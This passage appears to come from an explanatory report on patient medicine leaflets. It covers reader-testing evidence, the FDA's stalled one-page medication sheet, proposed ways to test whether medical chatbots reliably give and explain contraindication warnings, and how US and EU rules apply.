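Much of the trouble with long leaflets seems to be that readers can't find the information they need. When people looked up facts in three leaflets that complied with EU rules, they found 75% of them and understood about 90% of what they found, so they found and understood roughly 68% overall. Perfectly clear wording would have raised that to 75%, and perfect navigation to 90%. Redesigned versions helped people find more information more quickly.

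A leaflet that follows the official template can still be hard to navigate. In another test, a key point passed if at least 16 of 20 readers could find and understand it. Of 15 key points, three passed in a leaflet built on the European Commission's model, and eight passed in one built on information-design principles.

Researchers added a summary box to the top of a patient leaflet and tested it on 80 people. Readers liked the box, but it didn't help them find or understand information. In a later test with 20 people, nearly all used the box at the start, but then turned to it for only 39% of the relevant questions. A box might still work for a single contraindication, because stating one prohibition is simpler than summarising a whole leaflet.

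Yang and colleagues rated how certain the evidence from all 27 studies is for each kind of outcome.

| Outcome | Certainty |
|---|---|
| People find information more easily after a redesign | Moderate |
| Words such as "common" make side effects seem more likely than numbers do | Moderate |
| People understand and know more | Low |
| People take their medicines differently | Low |
| People make fewer errors or come to less harm | Very low |

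Rewording and redesign fairly clearly help readers find information. They probably also improve understanding, since many results were positive, but the studies measured it in different ways and readers still failed to understand some critical messages. We don't know whether they reduce errors and injuries, and the evidence on those outcomes is rated "very low" because studies are lacking.

A study that counted injuries would have to be enormous. If 2% of the people who get a drug have a contraindication, one in ten of those take it anyway, and one in 20 of those come to serious harm, then one person in 10,000 is injured. If a better leaflet halved that number, a trial with 100,000 patients in each group would expect about five injuries instead of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial that counted wrong decisions would need far fewer people, because wrong decisions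 are 20 times as common as injuries in this example.

Tests of complete tasks would also help. Researchers tested a prototype label for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, with 710 people. They found that 98.2% understood that they should give the first dose and 90.3% understood that they should call emergency services immediately, but only 81.1% got the whole sequence right, including checking the person, giving the dose and calling for help. Someone with a contraindication also has to get several steps right in order. For this reason, Yang and colleagues want regulators to name a few "must-pass" messages in advance, each with its own pass mark, much as the FDA did for Opill's critical warnings.

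### A one-page sheet that is still a proposal

Patient Medication Information, the one-page sheet that the FDA proposed in 2023, would put this research into practice, and the trial with 1,397 adults is some of the best evidence for it. But in September 2025, the government's regulatory agenda listed the rule under "long-term actions", the category for rules that an agency doesn't expect to move forward within a year. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress set up to support the FDA, still published a report in February 2026 on what patients want. Yang and colleagues were still describing the sheet as a proposal in October 2026, and for now patients keep getting the long guides.

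If the FDA finishes the rule, the hardest decision about contraindications will be what to leave out. One page holds perhaps a quarter of the words in an average Medication Guide. Sumatriptan's approved patient text is much longer than a page, yet its "Do not take" list still omits the two-week rule on MAO-A inhibitors. A writer with less space could drop more of these details, or could use the whole page for the few facts that should stop someone from taking the drug. The second option seems better, but a company might worry about leaving out a side effect that a patient later suffers.

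Some patients leave the pharmacy with nothing in writing, so Yang and colleagues recommend checking that people receive the right document. They prefer a short printed page alongside a digital version that can be searched, enlarged or read aloud. Hardly any of the studies compared paper with digital delivery.

### Testing an answer that changes for each reader

Every test in this section used a fixed text. The reader tests that European law requires for leaflets also use a fixed text. According to the research organisation Ibis Reproductive Health, the FDA requires studies before a prescription drug can be sold over the counter, and these use a fixed text too. In both cases, the company prints the version it tested. A chatbot may word the ulcer warning differently for each person who asks about ibuprofen, and may leave it out for some.

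One solution is to have chatbots use fixed wording for the most important contraindications. For each medicine, a regulator or company could write these in a few sentences and test them as it would test a label. The chatbot would have to display the sentences word for word whenever it discussed taking the drug, and could explain them in its own words underneath. Like a sticker on a bottle, the fixed text would have room for only a few warnings, and people would stop noticing it because it appeared every time.

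Another option is to treat the variation as part of what the test measures. Each participant would ask about a medicine in their own words, get a fresh answer, and then say whether they would take it. The score would cover both the chatbot's omissions and the reader's misunderstandings. Suppose 95% of answers included the ulcer warning and 94% of the people who saw it understood it. Each figure is above the 90% target for critical warnings on nonprescription labels, but only about 89% of users would both see and understand the warning. Some participants would need to have had an ulcer, and, as in the Opill study, the researchers shouldn't tell them why they were chosen.

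Testing a chatbot this way would be expensive. HRA Pharma's final comprehension study needed 477 people for one pill, while a chatbot answers questions about thousands of medicines and its maker may update the model every few months. Testers would have to concentrate on drugs for which a missed contraindication does the most harm, such as isotretinoin. For the rest, they could use the pharmacy study's method of having people pose as patients. A team could ask a chatbot the same few hundred questions every month, with and without details such as a past ulcer, and have pharmacists check the answers. This would catch missing warnings but wouldn't show whether patients misunderstood the warnings they were given.

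Readability scores would take much less work, and researchers already use them widely for AI-written patient materials. But *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials*, a recent review, used the easiest-to-read score for each set of materials to estimate the best the models could do. A safety test should look at the worst answers, especially any that leave out a warning the patient needed, because patients can't choose to get the chatbot's best answer.

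### What US and EU rules cover

No general rule in the United States or the European Union requires a chatbot to pass this kind of test. In both places, the rules that apply depend largely on what the maker intends the software to do. The FDA can regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, but not software that advises patients. The EU's Medical Device Regulation likewise covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose.

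The EU's AI Act adds a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It also sets stricter requirements, still being phased in, for AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Telling users they are talking to an AI does little to help a woman who doesn't know that her old ulcer affects which drugs she can safely take.

The rules on leaflets and Drug Facts labels bind the company that sells the medicine, so they don't cover a chatbot maker that sells no medicines. Medical device rules might cover a chatbot whose maker sells it for checking medicines, but probably not one whose maker offers it as a general assistant, even if both give the same incomplete answer about ibuprofen.
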